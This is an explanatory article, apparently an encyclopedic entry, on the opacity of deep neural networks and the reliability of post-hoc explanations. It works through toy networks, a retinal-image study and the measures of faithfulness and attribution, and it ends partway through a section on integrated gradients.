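# Post-hoc explanations of deep-network outputs and their reliability

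## What a deep network computes, and what its developers cannot read

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers choose a layout for the arithmetic and a procedure that sets the millions or billions of numbers in it from examples, instead of writing the rules that connect input and output. The finished network may predict very well, and anyone who has the numbers can compute its outputs. But it is opaque, because nobody, including its developers, can put its internal values into meaningful terms or work out from the numbers why it gave a particular output.

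Post-hoc explanations are a response to this. After training, a separate procedure, or the model itself when prompted, produces a readable account of an output, such as a heatmap laid over a photograph, a list of words with weights, a named concept, or a sentence giving reasons. An account can be easy to read and still misdescribe the model.

### From input to score

Take a staircase light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. A network with two inputs, two hidden units (the units between input and output) and two final scores can reproduce this. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero:

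*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the units' activations for that input. A second round of weights turns them into two final scores, 7*h*₁ − 14*h*₂ for "on" and a constant 3.5 for "off". The last step, softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With one switch up, the scores are 7 and 3.5, the powers are about 1,097 and 33, and the softmax value for "on" is 1,097 / 1,130, or 0.97.

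| Switches up | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score "on" | Score "off" | Softmax for "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

This network has twelve weights and biases, some of them zero, and a person can read all of them. The unit *h*₁ counts the switches that are up, *h*₂ responds only when both are up, and the weight of −14 cancels the count in that case.

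The weights of a real network come from training rather than being chosen by hand. Training starts from random values, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the known answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. A common measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct answer. The loss is 0.03 if that value is 0.97, and 3.5 if the value is 0.03. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight. In the one-switch example, the slope for the weight of 7 is 0.97 − 1, or −0.03, so with a step size of 0.1 training would move the weight to 7.003. If the correct answer had been "off", the weight would have dropped to about 6.9. Training repeats such corrections a very large number of times, and none of them assigns a meaning to a weight.

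### A network that predicted sex from the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, followed this procedure with photographs of the back of the eye. They used almost 1.8 million images from 284,335 patients, of whom 48,101 came from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and 236,234 from EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease. Each network had 22 million parameters (weights and biases), and the researchers averaged the outputs of ten networks trained on the same data. They stopped training when performance on a held-back set of images no longer improved. The journal version, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2018), appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

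It was unsurprising that the network could estimate blood pressure from retinal images, because high blood pressure can leave visible marks on the retina. Its ability to predict sex was more surprising. On new patients, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, it reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 in both groups. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of retinal photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, the network gives the woman's the higher score for "female" 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

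Poplin and colleagues did not test doctors on the same task, but Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later did in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. Before any training in the task, their 26 ophthalmologists performed no better than chance or a group of 31 non-experts.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that outsiders could not examine the original network because its developers did not share it. The signal still seems real. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank images, and it classified 82.9% of images correctly. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier study whose network reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many training images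 as the original.

### What a score of 0.97 means

The 0.97 in the retinal study summarizes performance over thousands of patients, while the 0.97 from the staircase network is a softmax value for a single input. The two are easy to confuse. If a retinal network outputs 0.97 for "female" on one photograph and a doctor asks why, the number doesn't answer the question, because it only restates the classification with a degree attached. The staircase network's score can be explained as a count of switches with a correction for the case where both are up. There is no such description of how the retinal network's 22 million parameters produce its score.

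The softmax score also need not be a probability in the ordinary sense. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 97% of the photographs with a score of 0.97 for "female" show a woman's eye. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. If both final scores in the staircase network were doubled, from 7 and 3.5 to 14 and 7, the softmax value would rise from 0.97 to 0.999, but every decision would stay the same. AUC would also stay the same, because doubling the scores in a two-way classification doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

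Training can push scores in this direction. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, widening the gaps between the final scores still reduces the loss, as in the step from 7 to 7.003, so the outputs can drift towards certainty with no gain in accuracy. One has to measure how far a given network has drifted. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) points to extreme cases, in which someone has altered images by amounts no person can see and networks misclassify them badly while remaining "extremely confident".

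### What developers know

All of this holds even with full access to the network. Poplin's team could have printed every parameter of their network and every activation for any photograph. They also knew the layout, the images, the labels and the quantity that training reduced. Duede describes the mathematical details of such a network as fully transparent and open to direct inspection. The inputs and outputs also have plain meanings, since the inputs stand for the pixels of a photograph and the outputs for facts about a patient.

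In a linear regression that predicts people's body weight from their height, the coefficient is the predicted increase in kilograms for each extra centimetre. A weight between two hidden units has no such interpretation. Even in the staircase network, the 7 is partly arbitrary, because doubling the weights and bias of *h*₁ and replacing the 7 with 3.5 leaves every output unchanged. Swapping the two hidden units along with their connections also leaves every output unchanged, and a layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Two networks can therefore produce the same output for every input and have almost no weights or biases in common.

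Duede, drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, says that nobody can state the high-level rules that take the network from input to output, or explain how the weights carry out whatever rules there are. The retinal network's developers could not tell whether it was measuring an angle between blood vessels, comparing shades of red or doing something that has no name in ophthalmology. They were even less able to identify the weights responsible.

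### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on what they can claim to know. A process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science who builds on Humphreys, argues that deep networks are opaque in two ways. How-opacity concerns how training changed the network's function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network learned, meaning the features of the data that its success depends on.

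Boge argues that these dimensions are separate because researchers can work on either with variables that play no part in the other. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output as training progressed. They reported that the layers first gained information about the output, then lost information about the input. (Later work found that this result depends heavily on which nonlinear function the units apply.) The inputs were dots on a sphere, and what they represented did not matter because the study was about how networks come to their function.

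Chang and colleagues, who are particle physicists, did the reverse in 2018. They used a network that separated simulated traces of a hypothetical particle from ordinary background events. Without considering how the network had changed during training, they reweighted the data so that one physical quantity, such as the particle's reconstructed mass, no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. For one version of the particle, reweighting by mass was enough to eliminate the network's ability to discriminate. For another, the network kept some ability until the researchers also reweighted by a quantity related to the angles at which the decay products fly off.

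The method requires a list of candidate quantities. The physicists had one because they understood the simulation that produced their data, but ophthalmologists had no agreed list of how women's retinas differ from men's. The retinal network is therefore a much harder case of what-opacity than the physics example.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard draws a somewhat different distinction, between training-opaque and inference-opaque networks. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how its parameters came from the training data, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general, it gives output *y* for input *x*. A doctor can similarly explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to earlier cases (these symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer) or to the input (this patch on the scan looks like a tumour).

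Training-opacity is close to Boge's how-opacity, but inference-opacity and what-opacity are less alike. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, whereas experts commonly describe several older learning methods as inference-opaque. Søgaard observes that if Boge is right, the two notions must differ. They also differ in practice, since someone might establish that a retinal network depends on the angle between two vessels and still be unable to trace how its layers turn that angle into a score.

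Søgaard also asks which property of deep networks makes them opaque. He tests each candidate by adding it to a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if-then rules), and checking whether the model becomes unreadable. Size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity, since nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions. It is not enough to cause training-opacity, because each number in such a tree still comes from overall counts in the training data that anyone can recompute. Continuous values and nonlinear steps cause neither kind of opacity. The staircase network supports this, since it remains readable even though its softmax outputs are continuous and its hidden units are nonlinear.

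If size is a source of opacity, short explanations are limited by their length. Søgaard gives the example of a simple film-review classifier, whose classification of a 100-word review can be explained by saying that eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, the number of words that affect the classification soon exceeds what a reader can keep in mind, so any explanation of readable length has to leave most of them out.

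### Units without fixed meanings

Boge also makes the stronger claim that a network's parameters need not have any content for the network to predict well. He contrasts networks with the equation for a damped oscillation, which can describe a weight on a spring or the concentration of a chemical. In either use, each symbol in the equation has a physical interpretation, such as the strength of the damping. In a network, only the input and the output need one. The staircase network could also be used for the logical "exclusive or", with true and false statements in place of switches, without reinterpreting parameters such as the −14.

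However, a person can find out after the fact that unit *h*₂ in the same small network responds when both inputs are 1. A referee put a similar objection to Boge. In networks that classify images, researchers have tied particular units to recognisable features such as edges or hues. A trained network might therefore contain an internal model of its data that people could learn from directly. Boge answers that a model is something people use, and that the internal model does not exist until a scientist constructs it by interpreting the network.

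This settles how Boge wants to use the word "model", but it does not change the fact that some units detect edges. A narrower version of his claim still holds. A network can predict well without anyone having assigned meanings to its parameters, so good prediction is not evidence that the parameters have tidy meanings.

Duede reaches a similar position by examining the evidence from a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements. The network's developers inspected its activations and reported that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers were more related to interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that their interpretation assumes from the start that the layers hold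 such contents. This is a good objection to interpreting activations by eye, but it would be weaker against an experiment in which someone changed the activations and correctly predicted the effect on the output.

A unit that responds to something recognisable usually responds to other things too. Geoffrey Hinton described this arrangement in 1984 as distributed representation, in which each unit stands for a set of items and the network encodes a particular item by the overlap of its active units' sets. For example, two units can encode three features with the patterns (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (1, 1) for water. The first unit is active for both fur and water, so its activation alone does not show which is present. A thousand units can encode a thousand features if each unit encodes one, while pairs of those units give 499,500 patterns. However, patterns that share units can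 be ambiguous. An image with both fur and wheels would produce the pattern for water, but this does little harm if the two rarely occur together.

Training does not prevent such sharing, because the loss depends on the outputs, and a mixture that later layers can separate works as well as an unmixed arrangement. On the strongest reading of distribution that Duede considers, every unit helps encode everything, and changing a single weight or repeating the training alters what every unit contributes. He concludes that there is no good conceptual reason to expect individual units to have specifiable meanings. Whether some do is an empirical question. One attempt to answer it uses sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned entries.

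### The heatmaps offered as an explanation

Poplin and colleagues tried to identify what their predictions were based on. They trained further networks on the same images, one for each risk factor, using a technique called soft attention. These networks compute a weight for each region of an image, and a heatmap shows the weights as colour over the photograph. Three ophthalmologists then examined 100 heatmaps for each factor, in shuffled order and without knowing which prediction each map belonged to, and ticked the features it highlighted.

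The maps highlighted blood vessels in 98% of cases for systolic blood pressure and 95% for age. The team called this encouraging, since a cardiologist would expect to find the evidence in the vessels. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted nothing specific. For sex, the ophthalmologists judged that 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, 71% the vessels and 50% non-specific features. The preprint describes the sex maps as primarily highlighting the optic disc, but they highlighted the vessels nearly as often.

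The heatmaps came from different networks than those that achieved the 0.97. The attention networks were smaller and, by the team's account, less powerful, and the preprint reports no check that the large network depended on the same regions. Even a heatmap of the large network would not have shown which feature it used, because the optic disc might matter for its shape, its colour or the angles at which the vessels leave it. Delavari and colleagues likewise caution that their own retinal heatmaps mark the areas that matter to a classification but do not identify the features. Several groups have since looked for the cue. According to Dieck and colleagues, ophthalmologists' early guesses included the distance from the optic disc to the centre of vision, the thickness of the optic nerve head and, less seriously, traces of mascara.

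## What a post-hoc explanation is and when it is faithful

Even if Poplin's team had drawn their heatmaps from the network that made the predictions, each heatmap would have been a separate object from the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the relation as *g* = *E*(*h*), where *h* is the trained model, *E* is the explanation method, and *g* is the explanation, a readable object such as a heatmap or a list of weighted words. To explain a single output, *E* also takes the input that led to it.

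Oh and Jin describe the explanation *g* as a model of the network *h*. A retinal network already represents something in the world, so a heatmap of it is "a representation of a representation". They say the same of the most detailed explanations, including those that trace circuits inside a network. Faithfulness therefore depends only on how well an explanation matches the network, and a faithful explanation can still be wrong about eyes.

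Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model itself works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all its calculations in reasonable time, as with the staircase network. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Transparency can also apply to the training procedure, for example when it provably always reaches the same solution. Even a linear model may not be transparent. It can be too large to simulate, and Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

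Post-hoc explanations give people information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions did. The advantage of post-hoc explanations is that developers can add them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. Lipton adds that the division between post-hoc explanations and showing how a model works isn't absolute, since some post-hoc methods are meant to show what particular parameters do.

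The translation from *h* to *g* has four steps, each of which can introduce distortion: choosing a question, choosing a vocabulary for the answer, fitting an account in that vocabulary to the model, and displaying the result.

### Choosing the question

The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has no single right answer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to introduce the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" (what happened) and "foil" (the alternative the questioner has in mind). "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because heat is a reason to do either.

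The same applies to networks. Suppose an image network gives a photograph final scores of 6 for "husky", 5 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", and that a patch of grey fur added 3 to both "husky" and "wolf" but nothing to "cat". The fur helps explain why the network chose "husky" over "cat", but not why it chose "husky" over "wolf". A heatmap for "husky" that highlights the fur doesn't specify the foil, so a reader wondering about wolves will wrongly conclude that the fur explains why the network didn't choose "wolf", even though the heatmap is correct. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) therefore recommends stating the foil.

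Someone may also want to know why the network chose "husky" for today's photograph of a dog but "wolf" for yesterday's photograph of the same dog. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate type of question because it compares two actual situations rather than an actual outcome and a hypothetical one. An explanation of the output for today's photograph alone cannot answer it.

### Choosing the vocabulary

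An image network receives pixels, and a list of important pixels would mean little to anyone. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, use the term interpretable representation for the vocabulary that replaces the raw numbers. They argue that this vocabulary already determines which question an explanation answers. (The journal version is *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (2024).)

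Explanations for images usually describe the input as a set of patches. An algorithm divides the image into patches, often along edges, and a list of ones and zeros records which are present, with all ones for the original image. To measure how much a patch matters, the explanation method sets its entry to zero, hides the patch and recomputes the network's output.

The way an image is divided into regions limits what an explanation can express. If one region covers both a dog's ear and the snow behind it, the region's score can't separate the two. Smaller regions reduce this problem, but many of them won't match anything a person can name. No set of regions can express a dependence on shape or colour itself, which was the problem with the optic disc.

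An image network cannot accept a picture with a hole in it, so a method that hides a patch has to paint over it, and the choice of colour can change the explanation. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, a network gave a photograph a score of 83% for "Eskimo dog", and they then covered every region except one. The score was still 77% when they painted each covered region in its own average colour, but only 9% when they painted the regions black. Someone using average colours would conclude that most of the picture hardly mattered, the opposite of what the black version suggests.

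Sokol and Flach argue that covering regions with average colours only blurs the picture, leaving edges from which the network can still recognise the dog. They tested this on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 regions, covered more and more of them in random order, and measured how much the score for the original class changed. Average colours changed it less than any of six fixed colours or randomly chosen colours did, and the difference grew as the regions got smaller.

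This is good evidence against average colours. The six fixed colours had similar effects only on average over many photographs, and two colours with the same average effect can still rank the regions of a particular photograph differently. A large drop is also ambiguous, because a score of 9% might mean that black paint removed the evidence for a dog or that the network treats large black areas as evidence for something else.

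Text is easier in this respect, because language models can usually process a sentence with a word missing. How the text is split still matters, because a vocabulary of single words has no entry for "not good". Sokol and Flach therefore suggest including groups of words.

Numerical features are usually divided into bins, since people think in terms such as "high sugar content" rather than "70 g per 100 g". Sokol and Flach give the example of a feature *x*₂ with the value 6.5 and three bins: below 5, from 5 up to 7, and 7 or more. An explanation of this case has only one term for the feature, "*x*₂ is from 5 up to 7". The term is 1 for values inside the bin and 0 for all others, so it does not distinguish 3 from 12.

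Suppose a model's score falls as a feature rises, from 0.9 in the lowest bin to 0.5 in the middle one and 0.1 in the highest. A simple linear surrogate would compare the average score inside the middle bin with the average outside it, so its result can change with the sampling even though the model stays the same. If the method samples equally many low and high values, the outside average is 0.5 and the feature seems irrelevant. If three quarters of the outside values are low, the outside average is 0.7, and being in the middle bin seems to reduce the score by 0.2. If three quarters are high, being in the middle bin seems to increase the score by 0.2.

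Sokol and Flach derive that, for linear surrogates in general, the importance scores depend on how many sampled points fall in each bin, and that only the bin boundaries around the explained value affect them. They note that someone could exploit this to manipulate an explanation while using valid bins and samples. Repeated runs can also disagree, because a method that starts from a 0, meaning "outside the bin", has to pick an actual number there at random.

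They propose using a decision tree to choose the bins, so that each contains cases with similar outputs. On four data sets, the trees produced fewer and more uniform groups than bins based on quartiles. However, the experiment used the data sets' true labels instead of a model's outputs, so it only suggests that trees would group a network's outputs equally well.

### Fitting and displaying the account

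An explanation can have a good vocabulary and still describe the network badly. The two switches are the ideal vocabulary for the staircase network, but a linear surrogate can give each switch only one weight. Fitting the surrogate to all four settings makes both weights zero, because moving either switch turns the light on as often as it turns it off. The surrogate then outputs 0.5 for every setting. A reader would conclude that neither switch matters, even though moving either one always changes the light.

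Fitting the surrogate near a single input makes it more accurate there. For example, when only the first switch is up, flipping either switch gives two neighbouring settings. A linear surrogate with a weight of 0.94 for the first switch and −0.94 for the second matches the network exactly on all three settings. But when only the second switch is up, which is two flips from the original setting, the same surrogate gives −0.91 while the network gives 0.97, so the weights are accurate only near the input where they were fitted.

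In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) criticize many methods for having settings like this with no stated meaning. LIME, a widely used method for fitting local surrogates, requires the user to choose a neighbourhood, but it is not clear which aspect of the explanation this choice is supposed to control.

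The last step is to show the account to someone. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowd workers to rate how important highlighted words were. The ratings depended partly on factors other than the highlighting, including word length, sentence length and how many examples the worker had already seen. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with Wikipedia texts instead of restaurant reviews and a different attribution method. The effects appeared even when the highlighting was random. Readers can therefore misjudge which words mattered even when the scores are exactly right. Schuff and colleagues describe two corrections that offset the effects of word length and repeated exposure.

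### Five properties and some hard cases

Researchers use several words for the ways in which an explanation can be good, and they don't use them consistently. Some treat "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness. Others use "completeness" for the requirement that attributions add up to a certain total. The meanings used here differ in what one compares with what:

| Property | Comparison |
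|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation with what the model's output in fact depended on |
| Plausibility | The explanation with what a person finds convincing |
| Fidelity | The outputs of a surrogate with the outputs of the model |
| Completeness | What the explanation covers with what its intended use requires |
| Stability | Explanations of similar inputs with each other |

In their natural language processing (NLP) paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. For example, suppose a network wrongly reports a fracture in a healthy wrist because a technician left a metal marker on the X-ray plate. A heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful, and it is what a developer needs to find the fault. But a radiologist who grades heatmaps by how well they match the bones would reject it.

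Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on the correct answers, since both bring in ideas of what the model should have done. On this view, Poplin's team were responding to plausibility when the highlighted blood vessels encouraged them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This argument is convincing for opaque models, but people can check a method on a network they already understand, as with the linear surrogates for the staircase network.

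An explanation can also be convincing while describing something the model never did. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose actions and a second model learned to explain the strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. Training rewarded the second model for matching those explanations, whether or not the first model acted for the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

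An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps more and would make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Fidelity is a matter of outputs, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still work differently from the model. An alternative to the staircase network could have these hidden units:

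*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

If the alternative's score for "on" is 7*h*₁ + 7*h*₂, it gives the same scores as the original in all four settings. But one of its units responds when only the first switch is up, and the other when only the second is, whereas the original counts switches and then corrects the count. If we replace the switches with dimmers that can take any value from 0 to 1, the scores can differ. With both dimmers at 0.5, the original's score for "on" is 7 and the alternative's is 0.

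Jacovi and Goldberg report that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The two staircase networks are a counterexample as long as their inputs are switches, because a method that correctly described how each network works would fail the test.

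It is less clear whether an explanation must be equally faithful to two networks that give the same output for every possible input. It must be if faithfulness concerns only how outputs depend on inputs. If faithfulness concerns the computation in between, the explanation might be faithful to one network and not the other.

Stability tests likewise assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The original staircase network with dimmers violates this assumption too. Its score for "on" is 6.93 both when the dimmers are at 0.49 and 0.5 and when they are at 0.51 and 0.5. Turning up the first dimmer slightly raises the score in the first case but lowers it in the second, because the correction starts when the two values add up to 1. A faithful account of that dimmer's influence therefore has to reverse between two almost identical inputs. Conversely, a method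 that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Instability may come from the method or from the model, so it is a reason to investigate.

Finally, an explanation can be true but too coarse to be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the heatmap is incomplete for their purpose because it adds nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. It could still be complete enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the network relies on a label in the corner of the image.

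### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers usually treat faithfulness as all or nothing and then refute a method by finding a counterexample. They consider this unproductive because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so for some inputs it will not match that reasoning. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. If every method has counterexamples, finding another one does little to show whether a method is good enough to use.

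They propose asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. One could grade a method by model and task, since it might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. One could also grade it by type of input and rely on its explanations only where they are faithful. The local surrogate for the staircase network would do well under such a scheme, since it is exact in three settings and people could learn not to use it in the fourth.

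Grading faithfulness on a scale is a sensible response to the search for counterexamples, but it requires a formal definition of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg left to other researchers. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and argued that an explanation must also match the chain of causes that people take it to describe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, arguing that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers can inspect the activations, but they have no description of the process in the same terms as the explanation to check it against.

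Researchers therefore change the input and see what happens to the output, but there are several ways to do this. Take the short film review "Superb, never dull" and suppose that a classifier gives these scores for "favourable":

| Words left in | Score |
|---|---|
| superb, never dull | 0.95 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| never dull | 0.70 |
| superb, dull | 0.50 |
| never | 0.40 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures of faithfulness, can disagree about which explanation is better. For example, one explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "never". Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted words remain, and a smaller drop is better. The drop is 0.05 for "superb" and 0.55 for "never", which favors "superb". Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the highlighted words, and a larger drop is better. The drop is 0.25 for "superb" and 0.45 for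 "never", which favors "never".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error from using attributions to predict how the score changes when the input does. In their view, the measures differ because the general demand for accuracy leaves several choices open, not because some measures are inaccurate. That demand doesn't determine whether highlighting a word means that the word is enough for the output or that the output depends on it, which changed inputs to compare, or how to combine the comparisons into one number.

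*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead requires that a faithful explanation help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is easy to test, but someone with a description of the alternative staircase network could predict the original network's output for every setting of the switches and still be wrong about how it works.

Most researchers do not spell out such choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers included a claim to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what explanations should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners,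 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choices must come from the setting in which people use the explanation, and give credit refusals as an example. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. This rules out reasons that are merely plausible. The interpretation still allows different methods of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender may name the factors on which the applicant was furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed comparing the applicant with a single approved reference profile instead.

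A rejected applicant's largest shortfall might be in income when compared with applicants who were barely approved, but in length of credit history when compared with applicants in general. The main reason given in the notice would then depend on the comparison, and both reasons could be accurate. We can call either notice "sufficiently faithful" only if we specify which comparison it is supposed to report.

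## Explaining an output by scoring its inputs

Attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to one output. The scores depend on a comparison, as do the reasons in a lender's notice to a rejected applicant. The lender can state which comparison it used, but in most attribution methods the comparison is built into a formula and is not visible in the finished heatmap or list of weights.

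Take a fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, whose readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ run from 0 to 1. A network with a single hidden unit turns them into an alarm level:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − 2*x*₂)

The hidden unit replaces negative results with zero, as in the staircase network (engineers call this operation ReLU). The alarm level is therefore *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ until that sum reaches 1, and it stays at 1 from then on. Either sensor can bring it to 1 alone. Suppose both sensors read 1 and someone wants to know which of them raised the alarm. Here are the answers of six common methods:

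| Method | Smoke | Heat | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the level change if this reading changes slightly? |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | How far does the level fall if only this reading drops to 0? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | If both readings rose from 0 together, how much of the rise in the level came through this one? |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this reading add on average, if the readings arrive one at a time in random order? |
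| Linear surrogate | 0.5 | 0.5 | What weight does this reading have in the linear formula that best fits the on-off combinations? |
| Counterfactual | move to 0.5 | move to 0 | What is the smallest change that brings the level down to 0.5? |

No row contains an arithmetic mistake. Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps, is missing because it needs a type of layer that the alarm doesn't have.

### Small changes and single removals

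The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input feature, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. One backward pass through the network computes it, using the same calculus that training uses for the weights. When both readings are 1, the sum inside the hidden unit is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, so the unit's activation is 0 and stays at 0 if a reading changes slightly. Both slopes are therefore 0, and no small change to either reading would affect the alarm. The sensors still contributed to the alarm level, because it would be 0 if both of them read 0.

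Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, using a one-sensor version of the same function. They propose a requirement called sensitivity, under which a feature must get a nonzero score if an input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the two outputs differ. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value, a common variation, doesn't help here because 0 × 1 is still 0. The problem also arises when the curve is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. This function rises from 0 to 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034.

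Leave-one-out replaces the small change with a large one. It removes a feature and subtracts the new output from the old:

score of *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *i*)

For photographs, the usual version is occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. For the alarm, removing a reading means setting it to 0. The level stays at 1 whichever reading is removed, because the other sensor is still at 1. The resulting scores of (0, 0) correctly show that neither sensor was necessary given the other, but they don't show that the alarm needed at least one.

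The opposite happens with an alarm whose level is *x*₁ × *x*₂. Removing either reading lowers the level from 1 to 0, so each sensor gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the level. If the scores are meant to divide the output among the features, leave-one-out gives too little credit to features that can substitute for each other and too much to features that only have an effect together.

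### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the flat stretch by averaging slopes over a whole path. The developer chooses a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of features. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, calculates each feature's slope at many points, averages the slopes, and multiplies each average by the distance the feature has moved:

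score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

With (0, 0) as the alarm's baseline, both readings equal α on the way to (1, 1), so the sum *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ is 3α, which reaches 1 when α is 1/3. Up to that point the slopes are 1 for smoke and 2 for heat, and afterwards both are 0. The average slopes over the path are therefore 1/3 for smoke and 2/3 for heat.

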